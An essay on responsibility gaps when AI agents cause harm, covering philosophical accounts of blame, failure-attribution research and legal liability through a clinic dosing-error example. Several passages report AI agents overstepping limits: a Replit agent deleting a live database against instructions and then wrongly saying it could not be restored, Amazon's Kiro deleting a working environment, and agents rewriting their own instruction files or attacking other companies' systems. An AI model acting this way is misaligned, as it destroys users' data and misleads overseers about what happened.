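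In the clinic's case, a worker agent reported a dose per kilogram as a fixed amount, and a patient fell ill. If the clinic's manager had tested the agents carefully beforehand and never seen such a mistake, everyone involved might fail to meet at least one condition for responsibility.

| Participant | Part in the mistake | Why blame may not fit |
|---|---|---|
| First worker agent | Misreported the dose | Probably cannot recognise moral reasons |
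| Second worker agent | None | Only searched for drug interactions |
| Planner agent | Put the wrong dose in the draft | Never saw the manufacturer's document, and probably cannot recognise moral reasons |
| Reviewer agent | Passed the draft | Had instructions to check only that the dose had a source, and probably cannot recognise moral reasons |
| Pharmacist | Signed the sheet | Had seen dozens of correct sheets and had reason to trust this one |
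| Manager | Chose the agents and wrote the checklist | Had tested them and found no such mistake |
| Model's developer | Trained the model | Could not foresee this misreading or control how the clinic used the model |

The agents' limited view of the task adds to the problem. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that an orchestrator has authority over the other agents but sees little of their reasoning, and that those agents control the work without knowing the wider context.

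Whether the humans are to blame depends on details that the table leaves out. If the clinic expected the pharmacist to compare each dose with the manufacturer's document and she had time, she was careless and there is no gap. If she had forty sheets to sign in an hour, she had little real control. Blaming her would make her what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who is blamed for a failure she could not prevent. The manager who gave her forty sheets might deserve the blame instead.

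### Many hands, no hands and autonomous machines

Philosophers have traced such gaps in responsibility to the number of people involved, the way a group combines its members' votes, and machines that nobody fully controls.

Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is "difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible" for the results, though some of them may well be to blame. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes the same difficulty with AI agents. When agents trigger one another's behaviour, responsibility is spread across their owners, users and designers. In a company, people can at least tell from the chain of command who was in charge. Agents often have no chain of command, although detailed logs could record what each one did.

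*The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021) discusses cases in which everyone may know exactly how each member voted and still find nobody responsible for the decision. Better records would not help in these cases. Philip Pettit's example is a discursive dilemma like that of the three colleagues on the train. Suppose three human reviewers at the clinic vote on whether a sheet's doses are correct, whether its warnings are complete and whether it covers children. Each finds a different fault, so the sheet passes every check by two votes to one. It goes out although all three think it should not, and each can point out that she reported the fault she saw.

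A single machine with a single owner can also produce a responsibility gap. In 2004, Andreas Matthias argued that manufacturers normally answer for defects in their products but cannot answer for a machine whose behaviour they can neither predict nor control. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), Matthias thought society must either ban such machines or accept that no one is responsible for what they do. Robert Sparrow extended the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007 and took the gap as a reason not to build them.

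These causes can reinforce one another. *Find the Gap* argues that software lacks the moral and emotional experience that would make it vulnerable to blame. The bigger problem, it argues, is that modern organisations divide work so finely that humans, who could bear responsibility, rarely have a role where they must answer to the people harmed.

### Whether the voters could have done otherwise

Braham and van Hees replied to Pettit in 2011 that the members of such a committee could have avoided responsibility. In their view, a person is responsible for an outcome if she helped cause it and had a reasonable alternative that would have made her less likely to do so. Each of the clinic's three reviewers could have voted no on all three questions, whatever she believed. A sheet goes out only if each question gets at least two yes votes, so at least two reviewers did not take this alternative,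 and those reviewers are responsible.

The reply works only if lying is a reasonable alternative. A clinic that asks reviewers whether the warnings are complete wants a true answer, and it could not use strategic votes to find faults. Braham and van Hees accept that a moral rule against strategic voting would bring the void back, but they think the rule is often out of place in committees. The clinic could avoid the problem by letting any reviewer stop a sheet, because a reviewer who saw a fault and let the sheet through would then have no excuse.

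Duijf and Van De Putte agree that strategic voting removes the void in this case, but they show that other procedures can produce one even if everyone is free to lie. In their example, three experts advise a government on a farm policy by voting on whether it will create inequality among farmers, whether it will produce a food surplus, and whether the country needs one. The government adopts the policy only if it creates no inequality and either produces a surplus that the country needs or produces none when none is needed. All three experts expect no inequality and an unneeded surplus, so the government rejects the policy, and this later proves to be a mistake.

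Each expert could have voted differently, but no other vote was clearly better at preventing rejection. For instance, one expert could have denied that there would be a surplus. But suppose one of her colleagues had predicted a surplus and a need for it, while the other had predicted a need but no surplus. The group would then have found a need by two votes to one. Her actual vote would have produced a majority for a surplus too, so the government would have adopted the policy. If she had denied the surplus, the government would have rejected the policy.

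Duijf and Van De Putte hold a voter responsible only if some other vote would have done at least as well in every possible situation and better in some. None of the experts had such a vote, so none is responsible. They prove that voids of this kind cannot arise when a yes on any given question always pushes the decision in the same direction. The clinic's checklist has this property, because meeting another requirement never makes a sheet less fit for release. The farm policy doesn't, because a surplus counts for the policy if the country needs food and against it otherwise.

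The definition assumes that the experts have no idea how the others will vote, and it leaves out how each expert formed her opinion. An expert who never looked at the figures on food supply might deserve blame for her carelessness even if no other vote was better.

### Why avoiding voids divides responsibility

Under a procedure without voids, people can still be responsible for different things. Braham and van Hees call this fragmentation. In their example, an economics department has to choose between Alice and Ben, who study social choice, and Charlie, an econometrician. The vote is a three-way tie, which the chair breaks in favour of Ben.

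A member who voted for Alice shares responsibility for the hiring of a social choice theorist, because a vote for Charlie would have made that less likely. That member is not responsible for the hiring of a man, since Alice was the only woman among the candidates. A member who voted for Charlie shares responsibility for the hiring of a man but not for the choice of field. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the result.

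Braham and van Hees proved in 2018 that any procedure with at least three possible outcomes and no dictator must sometimes leave a responsibility void or fragment responsibility. A dictator is someone who can bring about any of the possible outcomes whatever the others do. Responsibility is fragmented when the people responsible for an outcome are not all responsible for the same features of it.

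Braham and van Hees prefer fragmentation to a void. A void would let culpable managers escape responsibility after disasters such as the Bhopal gas leak, whereas people who know they will be responsible have a reason to prevent a repeat. But fragmentation makes blame hard to divide. To decide how much each committee member deserves, someone has to weigh the importance of hiring a man against that of hiring a theorist, and anyone who wants to avoid blame can dispute the weights.

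The theorem also applies outside committees. Two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. There are two equally likely places, and each friend goes to a different one. Neither had a better choice, so neither is responsible for the failure to meet. This example is harmless, but Braham and van Hees cite a similar coordination problem that helps keep sharecroppers in India poor.

However, the theorem assumes that every participant can bear responsibility. A procedure that is free of voids according to the theorem can therefore still leave no one responsible if some participants are AI agents without that capacity. If the chair who broke the tie were such an agent, nobody would be responsible for the choice of Ben in particular. Giving one such agent all the power would satisfy the theorem's conditions but assign all the responsibility to a program that cannot bear it.

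### Responsibility for the gap itself

When no one is responsible for a harm, someone may still be responsible for the fact that no one is. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) makes this idea precise with a stricter test than Braham and van Hees use. Under this test, an agent is responsible for a harm only if it could have guaranteed that the harm would not happen, whatever the others did.

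Two factories, A and B, each have 20 kilograms of a pollutant, and 15 kilograms in the river will kill the fish. If they decide at the same time, neither can guarantee that the fish survive, because the other might dump its pollutant. So even if both dump, nobody is responsible for the fish dying. The results change if B decides after A and knows what A did.

| A dumps | B dumps | Fish | Responsible for the deaths | Responsible for the gap |
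|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Live | – | – |
| No | Yes | Die | B | – |
| Yes | No | Die | No one | A |
| Yes | Yes | Die | No one | A |

If A holds back, B can save the fish and is responsible if it doesn't. By dumping, A removes this possibility and ensures that no one will be responsible for the deaths. Jiang and Naumov call A second-order responsible. In their everyday example, if a conference assigns a paper to a reviewer who never reads it, the reviewer is responsible. If the programme chair never assigns it to anyone, the chair is responsible for the lack of a responsible reviewer.

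With three factories acting in turn, it's possible that nobody is second-order responsible either, but then someone is responsible for that. Jiang and Naumov prove that if n agents each act once, in sequence, and the group could have avoided the harm, then someone always bears responsibility of some order up to n. They see this as an advantage over blaming groups. Suppose A doesn't dump, B dumps and then C dumps. B and C could have saved the fish by agreeing not to dump, but if we blame them jointly, each can blame the other. Only B is second-order responsible.

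In the third row of the table, A kills the fish single-handedly but, oddly, is responsible only for the gap. The strict test produces this result because A could not have guaranteed that B would behave. On Braham and van Hees's test, A would be responsible for the dead fish, because holding back would have made A less likely to cause their deaths. Part of the gap that the higher-order notion closes therefore comes from the definition of responsibility rather than the situation.

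The notion is more useful when those who act directly are not fit to bear blame. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023), which developed it in a more general setting, compares this with the case of children, whose guardians may have to answer for their crimes. The clinic's manager is in a position similar to a guardian's. If she could have made someone responsible for mistakes by assigning them to compare every dose with the manufacturer's document, then by assigning no one she allowed a gap in responsibility. She deserves blame for this only if she also knew, or should have known, that the check was necessary, a condition the formal definition does not include.

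*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) uses the same strict test to design groups without responsibility gaps. Three factories surround three lakes, A, B and C. The first can dump its load into A or B, the second into B or C, and the third into C or A. Two loads in one lake kill its fish. The factories act in order, so if the first chooses A and the second chooses C, fish die whatever the third does, and no one is responsible. If a single company controls the second and third factories, it can always put their loads into the two empty lakes, so it is responsible whenever fish die. A company that controls only the first two cannot guarantee that the fish survive, because the third factory may still dump into a lake that already has a load.

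The clinic could apply this by giving the pharmacist the manufacturer's document, the time to read it and the power to correct the sheet. Mohsen and Naumov also look for arrangements in which at least k agents are responsible for every harm, and prove that whenever such an arrangement is possible, k agents are enough. This could protect against a faulty agent, because another could always have prevented the harm. But when the agents are programs, "responsible" here means only that they had the power to prevent the harm.

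### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, make a more ambitious claim. They argue that in some groups of humans and AI agents, nobody could divide responsibility for an outcome properly, however good the audits and records. They require a division to meet four conditions:

- a participant gets a share only if it affected the outcome;
- no share is larger than the probability with which the participant could foresee the outcome, given what it knew and did;
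- at least one participant gets more than a trivial share;
- the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to groups with a feedback loop that includes at least one human and one AI agent. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure each AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how often it acts outside what humans would approve and one for how far its beliefs are independent of its supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest product among the AI agents in the loop. They argue that nobody in the loop can foresee its joint results with a probability above 1 − Λ. The shares of n members then add up to at most n(1 − Λ), which is less than 1 whenever

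Λ > 1 − 1/n

where n is the number of members in the smallest such loop. They call this threshold the Accountability Horizon. For a loop of three it is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.7, each member can bear at most 0.3, so a tenth of the responsibility is left over. Tibebu and Shemtaga confirmed the pattern in 3,000 computer-generated groups, but they note that these tests check only whether the model is consistent with itself.

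These conditions describe responsibility poorly. Shares of blame need not add up to 1. If two people together push a third off a cliff, each can be fully to blame for the death. Limiting responsibility to the foreseeable probability of harm is even less plausible. Someone who fires a gun into a wood with a 5 percent chance of hitting a walker is more than 5 percent responsible if the walker dies.

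The cap can also rule out a proper division of responsibility when autonomy is low. Suppose three people could each foresee only a 1 percent chance of an accident. Their shares can add up to at most 0.03, even if no AI agent involved has any autonomy. Tibebu and Shemtaga prove that a proper division exists below the threshold, but their proof excludes such cases by assuming that the members' chances of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 1. Many accidents are rare, so this assumption will often fail.

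The threshold also rises with the size of the loop, from 0.5 for two members to 0.9 for ten. By this measure, a larger loop makes responsibility easier to divide, whereas Thompson's problem is that more contributors make it harder. The results differ because the theorem lets each new member, including an AI agent, take a further share. In Tibebu and Shemtaga's hospital example, a physician exchanges information with a diagnostic program and a treatment program. Λ is 0.175, far below the threshold, and each of the three can bear up to 82.5 percent of the responsibility. But if only the physician can bear responsibility, at least 17.5 percent of it cannot be assigned to anyone.

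The theorem leaves out managers and designers. It covers outcomes that nobody outside the loop affects, and it takes the loop itself as given. In a real hospital, someone chose to connect the programs this way and could have chosen otherwise. The theorem also doesn't apply to the clinic's dosing sheet, because the planner and reviewer form a loop but the pharmacist only signs at the end, so no loop includes a human. Tibebu and Shemtaga would therefore count responsibility for the sheet as fully divisible, although perhaps no one is to blame for it.

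Tibebu and Shemtaga's work is more useful as a warning about feedback. When people and agents keep reacting to each other, the people will often find it hard to predict the result, and separating them from the agents can make it easier to say who could have foreseen what. They also acknowledge that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome, so the theorem depends on the assumption that responsibility has to rest with individuals.

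### Whether there are gaps at all

Some philosophers doubt that responsibility gaps exist or matter. According to *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Daniel Tigard argues that there is no gap if people can trace a machine's behaviour to a responsible human. If they can't, and the machine is not a fitting target of blame, he argues that nobody is, so the demand to blame someone has no basis and there is still no gap.

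Tigard is right that a strong wish to blame someone does not show that anyone deserves blame. But the patient's family might have a different complaint if the clinic used to have a pharmacist write the sheets. She would have been answerable for a careless mistake. The family can object to the clinic's decision to replace her with programs that are answerable to nobody, even if they accept that no one is now to blame for the wrong dose.

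Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that there are responsibility gaps, but their view allows for this complaint. They argue that a harm caused by a machine is either blameless or the indirect fault of designers, manufacturers, regulators or others who could have prevented it. Which it is depends on whether the machine exposed people to an unacceptable risk. If the clinic's agents make fewer dosing errors than a careful pharmacist would, and everyone took reasonable precautions, the patient's illness may be an accident, like a rare side effect of a well-tested drug. If the risk was too high, someone was probably wrong to accept it.

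Peter Königs is more concerned with whether responsibility gaps do harm than with whether they exist. Tibebu and Shemtaga place him among those who think existing institutions can cope with the remaining uncertainty. An insurer can compensate the patient and an inquiry can find the cause even if nobody deserves blame. Braham and van Hees's worry about incentives remains, because managers who expect never to be responsible have less reason to be careful. Penalties that don't depend on blame might give them a reason.

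Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that there is too much responsibility rather than too little. He considers a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong, but he would show contempt for the parents if he treated the death as none of his business. Kiener concludes that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they fulfilled that duty. Many people who build, test and operate an AI system meet this condition. The pharmacist would therefore owe the family an explanation, but there could still be no one to blame.

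Other sceptics accept that responsibility gaps exist but deny that AI creates a new one. Llorca Albareda (2024) argues in *Uncovering the Gap* that how we should understand the problem depends on whether an AI system can bear responsibility. If it cannot, it is one more contributor in a chain of people, and we face the familiar problem of many hands. If it can, we should treat it as a responsible collective agent, as some philosophers already treat corporations.

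Treating the clinic case as a problem of many hands works fairly well, because finding out whether anyone is to blame mostly means asking what the pharmacist, the manager and the developer knew and could have done. But in a problem of many hands, someone is usually to blame and nobody can tell who. If the clinic had perfect records and they showed that every person had taken reasonable care, that would resolve this difficulty but not the one Matthias describes, because if a human had read the document carelessly, somebody would have been at fault.

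Llorca Albareda accepts that people may now have to answer for the data and criteria used to train AI, and that AI systems affect more people because they are so numerous and widespread. This scale affects what people can be expected to know. A clinic that sees one misread dose in a year can honestly call it bad luck. But a developer whose model writes dosing sheets for ten thousand clinics may receive hundreds of reports of the same misreading, and can then no longer claim it was unforeseeable.

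## Tracing outcomes to people and holding them responsible

A developer that has received hundreds of reports of its model misreading a dose could have prevented the next misreading. To hold the developer responsible, someone must first show that the model's misreading made the patient ill, and then ask who could have stopped the error from reaching the patient. Researchers have tried to make the question of cause precise by measuring how much each participant contributed to an outcome.

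### Measuring a contribution

People usually treat causation as all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, allow for degrees. If an action helped cause an outcome, its degree of responsibility is

1 / (1 + k)

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the action decisive. If the action was not a cause, its degree is 0. When a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six could have reversed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. When the candidate wins 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

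At the clinic, the first worker agent, the reviewer agent and the pharmacist could each have kept the patient safe by doing better, so each has a degree of 1. If nine reviewers vote by majority and all pass the draft, four would have to change their votes before another reviewer's vote became decisive, so each reviewer's degree falls to 1/5. The clinic can lower every reviewer's degree just by adding more reviewers, even if none of them opens the manufacturer's document.

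These degrees need not add up to 1, so they cannot tell an insurer how to split a bill. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, always adds up to the total. For participant i among n participants, it is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of other participants, |S| is the number of members in S, and v(S) is 1 if their faults alone would cause the harm and 0 otherwise. A participant's share is the chance that, if the faults were added one at a time in random order, hers would be the one that made them enough to cause the harm.

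Suppose a harm requires a faulty plan and at least one faulty worker, and that the plan and both workers, A and B, are faulty. These three faults can be ordered in six ways.

| Order of the faults | Fault that completes the harm |
|---|---|
| Plan, A, B | A |
| Plan, B, A | B |
| A, plan, B | Plan |
| B, plan, A | Plan |
| A, B, plan | Plan |
| B, A, plan | Plan |

The planner's share is 2/3 and each worker's is 1/6. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, the planner's degree of responsibility is 1 and each worker's is 1/2, because one worker's fault would be decisive only if the other worker were sound.

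### Why these are not shares of blame

The planner's share would be 2/3 whether it was a program, a trainee given the wrong instructions or a saboteur. The calculation uses only what would have happened if someone had acted differently, but blame also depends on what a person knew, intended and could reasonably have done instead.

The shares also depend on who is counted. If a pharmacist has to sign the work before it can do harm, her signature is as necessary as the faulty plan. The planner's share then drops from 2/3 to 5/12, although the plan is as bad as before. The pharmacist's share is also 5/12, and each worker's falls to 1/12.

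Chockler and Halpern add a separate measure, "degree of blame", which takes into account what people know. They imagine ten marksmen who shoot a prisoner. One rifle has live bullets, the others have blanks, and nobody knows which is which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But each has a degree of blame of 1/10, which is the degree of responsibility he should have expected before he fired.

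If one sheet in a hundred contains a dangerous mistake, and signing such a sheet would be decisive, the pharmacist's degree of blame is 0.01. If recent errors should have led her to expect a mistake in one sheet in five, it rises to 0.2. The second pharmacist seems more blameworthy for signing without checking. But as a measure of moral blame, the number is too low for small risks, as is Tibebu and Shemtaga's cap. Chockler and Halpern point out that their definitions leave out intentions and alternatives, which moral judgements require.

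Lawyers can use Richard Wright's NESS test when no single action was decisive. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Each vote in an 11 to 0 election is a cause, because it belongs to a set of six votes that would have been enough to win, while the other five would not. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares this test with the structural approach and discusses a refinement that takes account of what is normal. People tend to pick out the unusual event as the cause. They would name the misread dose before the pharmacist's signature, though both were decisive, because she signs sheets every day.

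### Finding the step that went wrong

All these calculations require knowing what each participant did and what would have happened otherwise. With AI agents, an investigator often has only a long transcript. Researchers call the search for the decisive error "failure attribution". They call the agent that made that error "responsible", but mean only that it caused the failure.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which agents had to count the films that appear in two rankings. One agent retrieved a table that correctly listed *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. A second agent overlooked that entry when it compared the rankings, so a later step gave the answer as five films instead of six. The comparison is the decisive error, even though the wrong number appears at the end, because correcting the comparison would have made the answer right.

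The 2025 Who&When benchmark collects 184 failed runs of this kind, in which people marked the agent and the step at fault. The best method at the time identified the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases and the right step in only 14.2 percent.

Newer models do better even without special methods. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, asked GPT-5.6 and recent Claude models which step had failed. The models found the right step in 43 to 52 percent of short runs and 25 to 39 percent of longer ones. Zheng and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of much smaller models. For Qwen 7B, the classifier found the right step in 48 percent of short runs, compared with 14 percent for the best way of asking the model itself. A model that gives the wrong answer may therefore still contain some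 of the information needed to trace a failure.

Other researchers give the model a better-organised transcript. Deng and colleagues first map which steps used the results of earlier ones, then trace suspicious steps forwards and backwards. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and works back through the handoffs between agents, so the model has less to read. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses no language model to find the error. It trains a small program to rank the steps by the words and character strings in them.

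The results depend heavily on where the failures came from. *Who&When Pro* produced 12,326 failures by replaying the start of a successful run and then injecting one error, so the point where each failure began is known exactly. Other collections contain failures that happened naturally, including 220 from three agent systems in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026).

| Method | Failures tested | Right agent (%) | Right step (%) |
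|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly (Zheng and colleagues) | Who&When, short runs | 66.7 | 50.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly (Zheng and colleagues) | Who&When, longer runs | 82.1 | 35.7 |
| CoLFA with Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Luo and colleagues) | Who&When, all runs | 69.6 | 46.2 |
| DeFA with GLM-5.2 (Deng and colleagues) | Who&When, all runs | 72.3 | 52.7 |
| CoLFA with GLM-5.3-Flash (Luo and colleagues) | Natural, 156 steps on average | 52.3 | 23.6 |
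| DeFA with GLM-5.2 (Deng and colleagues) | Injected, 300 text runs | 85.4 | 80.3 |
| RecordRoute (Duan and colleagues) | Injected, 6,257 text runs | – | 90.9 |
| RecordRoute (Duan and colleagues) | Natural, three agent systems | – | 27.1 |

The 90.9 percent figure is probably a poor guide to real accidents. When Duan and colleagues hid the content words, so that the program could hardly tell what a step was about, it still found 86.8 percent of the injected errors, possibly because injected errors leave stylistic traces that natural mistakes would not. On agent systems that the program had not seen in training, it was right 49.0 percent of the time, about the same as always guessing the last step.

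A method that finds the right step half the time can still save an investigator work. In another test on natural failures, Duan and colleagues' program ranked the right step first in only 37.5 percent of cases, but placed it in the top three in 77.8 percent. A clinic could have a person examine those three steps, but it should not discipline someone because the program ranked their step first.

### Rerunning the accident

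Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a finished transcript cannot separate a cause from something that merely occurred alongside it. They say an investigator should restore the agents to an earlier point, change only the suspected cause and let them continue. The clinic could put "per kilogram" back into the first worker's report and check whether the finished sheet is correct. If the planner drops the words again, the worker's misreading was not the only problem.

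Restoring a run to an earlier point exactly is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. An investigator who only compared the copies with one another would have missed these differences. They arose because the saved files left out the position of the random number generator. Once that was saved too, every copy matched the original.

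Exact reruns may be impossible when a company provides the model over the internet, because the same input can produce different outputs. The investigator then has to compare many reruns. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) repeatedly resamples one step and measures how far the distribution of outcomes shifts. When several steps cause a failure together, it uses a Shapley estimate of each step's contribution. So far its creator has validated it only on artificial examples with known causes.

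Even a perfect rerun would miss some of the most important people. Failure attribution considers only the steps in a transcript, and neither the manager who wrote a weak checklist nor the executive who cut the time for checking took any of those steps. To identify them, the clinic would have to rerun the case with a different checklist or a less hurried pharmacist, so it would have to decide in advance that those choices are worth examining.

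### What developers, deployers and users control

A developer trains or supplies a model, a deployer sets up agents, and a user gives them tasks or relies on their work. One organisation can have several of these roles, as OpenAI did when its own agents attacked Hugging Face. *Agents of Chaos* describes a similar division of control between the model's provider, which shapes an agent through training and built-in limits, and the agent's owner, who uses instruction files, permissions and settings. In the paper's experiment, the agents could rewrite their own instruction files, so owners who allowed this gave up some control.

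Whether any of these people is negligent depends on whether they took reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. The American judge Learned Hand put the idea into a formula in 1947. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose it costs the clinic $15 of a pharmacist's time to compare a sheet with the manufacturer's document, and a misread dose would do $200,000 of harm. If one sheet in 10,000 contains such a mistake, the expected loss is $20, so the clinic should pay for the check. If the rate is one in 20,000, the expected loss is only $10. Courts seldom have such figures and do not treat the formula as exact, but it shows why the same omission can be negligent for one party and reasonable for another.

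Developers can fix a fault for all their deployers at once, but they usually cannot see a clinic's checklist or how tired its pharmacist is. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) holds that developers should design agents that need few permissions and should document honestly what those agents can and cannot do. Once the developer has warned the clinic in the documentation that the model sometimes drops "per kilogram", the clinic can no longer call that mistake unforeseeable.

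Deployers decide what an agent can damage. Medsker and Virmani report that a user told an agent on the coding platform Replit not to touch live data. The agent deleted a database covering more than 1,200 executives, then wrongly stated that nobody could restore it. The instruction was the wrong safeguard because the agent could ignore it. The deployer could have prevented the deletion by withdrawing the agent's permission to change live data. Investigators also need logs that record each action as it happens, because an agent's own account of an accident may be wrong, as it was here.

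Users control what they ask for and what they do with the answer. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, puts great weight on the second. His "Downstream Principle" holds that whoever accepts an offer is responsible for accepting it. The agent does not have to act on the language model's reply, its owner does not have to run the agent, and the end user does not have to use any of it. The principle fits the case of a pharmacist who signs without reading the manufacturer's document in front of her.

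It fits the patient badly. He is furthest downstream and could have refused the drug, but he had no way to know that the dose was wrong. It makes sense to hold someone responsible for accepting something only if they had a fair chance to check it. Burgess partly allows for this, since he thinks negligent policies by those who make an offer can shift the balance of blame.

It is harder to tell who controls agents when they belong to different organisations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that one organisation governs, agents that several organisations run under agreed rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no common authority. If the clinic runs all four of its agents, it can inspect or stop any of them. If its search agent consults a drug company's agent, the clinic needs an agreement that lets it see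 what that agent did. On the open internet, the clinic may not know whose agent supplied a false warning. But it still chose to let its agent rely on unknown agents for medical information, and that choice could be negligent.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting the problem in advance by keeping large groups of agents in controlled markets. Agents would reach outside data only through approved channels, and people would verify the agents' outputs before they affected the real world. This would preserve a trail for investigators, but the verifiers could become the easiest people to blame.

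### Blame on the nearest operator

That would make them moral crumple zones. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied accidents in highly automated systems and how the media covered them, and pointed out that blaming the operator also protects the technology. Operators are the easiest people to find, and they tend to take over at the worst moment, as the pilots of Air France Flight 447 did in 2009 when ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched itself off.

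Medsker and Virmani see the same pattern in an outage at Amazon in December 2025. Engineers had asked the company's coding agent, Kiro, to repair a fault. Kiro deleted the working environment and rebuilt it, which interrupted a service for customers in mainland China for 13 hours. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error", because an engineer's permissions were too broad. That may be true, but Amazon also had a rule that two people must approve such changes and had not extended it to agents, an omission that an engineer cannot fix alone.

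The operator is sometimes at fault as well. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its safety driver had been streaming a television programme and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The software had detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before the crash but did not identify her as one. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Elish's idea is most useful here as a reason to keep investigating after finding one careless person.

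A company can reduce the danger by giving reviewers real control. According to Medsker and Virmani, a reviewer needs to know why an agent proposes an action and whether it is reversible, and needs time to judge it and a veto that the system enforces. The pharmacist with forty sheets an hour lacks the time, and without the manufacturer's document she also lacks the information, so her signature protects the clinic from blame more than it protects patients from errors.

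The philosopher Isaac Taylor concluded that when no single person deserves the blame, holding the people involved collectively responsible will seldom help. Some accounts of collective responsibility do not fit the way people build and use AI. Others do fit, but the responsibility they establish is too weak to remove the problems of having no one to blame.

The clinic's case suggests why. The developer's engineers, the manager and the pharmacist share no plan, and most have never met, so they are not acting together in Bratman's sense. Even if we said that they failed as a group to prevent the mistake, the patient's family would not know whom to ask for an apology, and each member could reply that she had done her own part properly. Blaming the group works better when its members could have organised themselves to prevent the harm, for instance if they had all met every month but never discussed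 errors.

### Paying without being at fault

Under vicarious liability, an employer has to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. This is because the employer profits from the work, can insure against accidents, and is well placed to prevent them. All three reasons also apply to a clinic that replaces a pharmacist with agents.

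The doctrine is hard to apply to software agents, however. It normally requires the employee to have committed a legal wrong, and a program that is not a legal person cannot commit one. A court or legislature could ask instead whether the agent's conduct would have been negligent in a human. It would also have to decide when an agent has strayed so far from its task that its deployer should not pay. An employer can often escape liability for damage an employee does on a private errand, but an agent that breaks into another company's computers to finish a task may be doing what its training rewarded.

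In many legal systems, people who keep tigers or use explosives are strictly liable, which means they must pay for the harm that results, however careful they were. If the same rule applied to agents, the patient would not have to prove what the manager should have foreseen. Deployers would also have a reason to avoid using agents where the risks exceed the benefits.

But the patient would still have to show whose agents caused the harm, which is difficult if several companies' agents contributed and none kept logs. Money also doesn't meet every legitimate demand. A strictly liable clinic pays the same whether it was careful or reckless, so the family cannot learn from the payment whether anyone did wrong. A rich company could also treat the payments as a cost of doing business.

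Luciano Floridi extended the idea from law to morality in a 2016 paper on "faultless responsibility". The paper deals with cases where many small actions, each harmless or nearly so, add up to something seriously wrong. He proposed assigning full moral responsibility by default to every agent in the network that contributed causally, whatever it intended. An agent is exempt if it can show that it was not involved. This is meant to make the network correct itself, because members who are all held responsible for the result have a reason to watch one another.

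At the clinic, this would give the developer, the manager and the pharmacist each a reason to ask whether the others were checking the doses. But unless her objection counted as an excuse, a pharmacist who objected to the checklist would unfairly bear as much responsibility as the manager who ignored her. The incentive also cannot work directly on an AI agent that does not care about being held responsible, so it has to work through the people who can change that agent.

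Trystan Goetze argued in 2022 that computing professionals should take responsibility for what their systems do even when they are not to blame, because they are "morally entangled" with the results. Parents often feel that they should apologise for damage their young children do and help repair it. A bystander who offered the same apology would seem confused, since he has no special connection to the child. A developer who dismissed a patient's illness caused by their system would be ignoring a connection like the parent's, even if nobody could have predicted the system's mistake.

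Kiener asks in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* whether a person can become responsible by saying so, much as someone gives permission by consenting. He defends taking responsibility after a harm has occurred, and rejects a proposal that military commanders should accept it in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do. On his view, a person who takes responsibility afterwards becomes answerable to the victims, not just liable to pay them. The clinic's director could say "this is mine to answer for", and the family would then be entitled to an explanation and an apology from her.

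Both proposals give the family a person to talk to, which insurance does not. Neither makes that person blameworthy, so neither will satisfy anyone who wants a wrongdoer to receive deserved punishment. They also depend on someone coming forward. Goetze thinks professionals ought to, but that obligation is of little use to the family if everyone ignores it. Lawyers may also advise the director to say nothing, because a court might treat her words as an admission of fault. Before deploying any agents, an organisation could reduce this problem by naming the person who will answer for them.

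### The law in December 2026

A new EU Product Liability Directive is about to replace rules from 1985. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. If a defect in a product causes death, injury, damage to private property or some loss of data, the manufacturer must compensate people for the harm, even if the manufacturer was not negligent.

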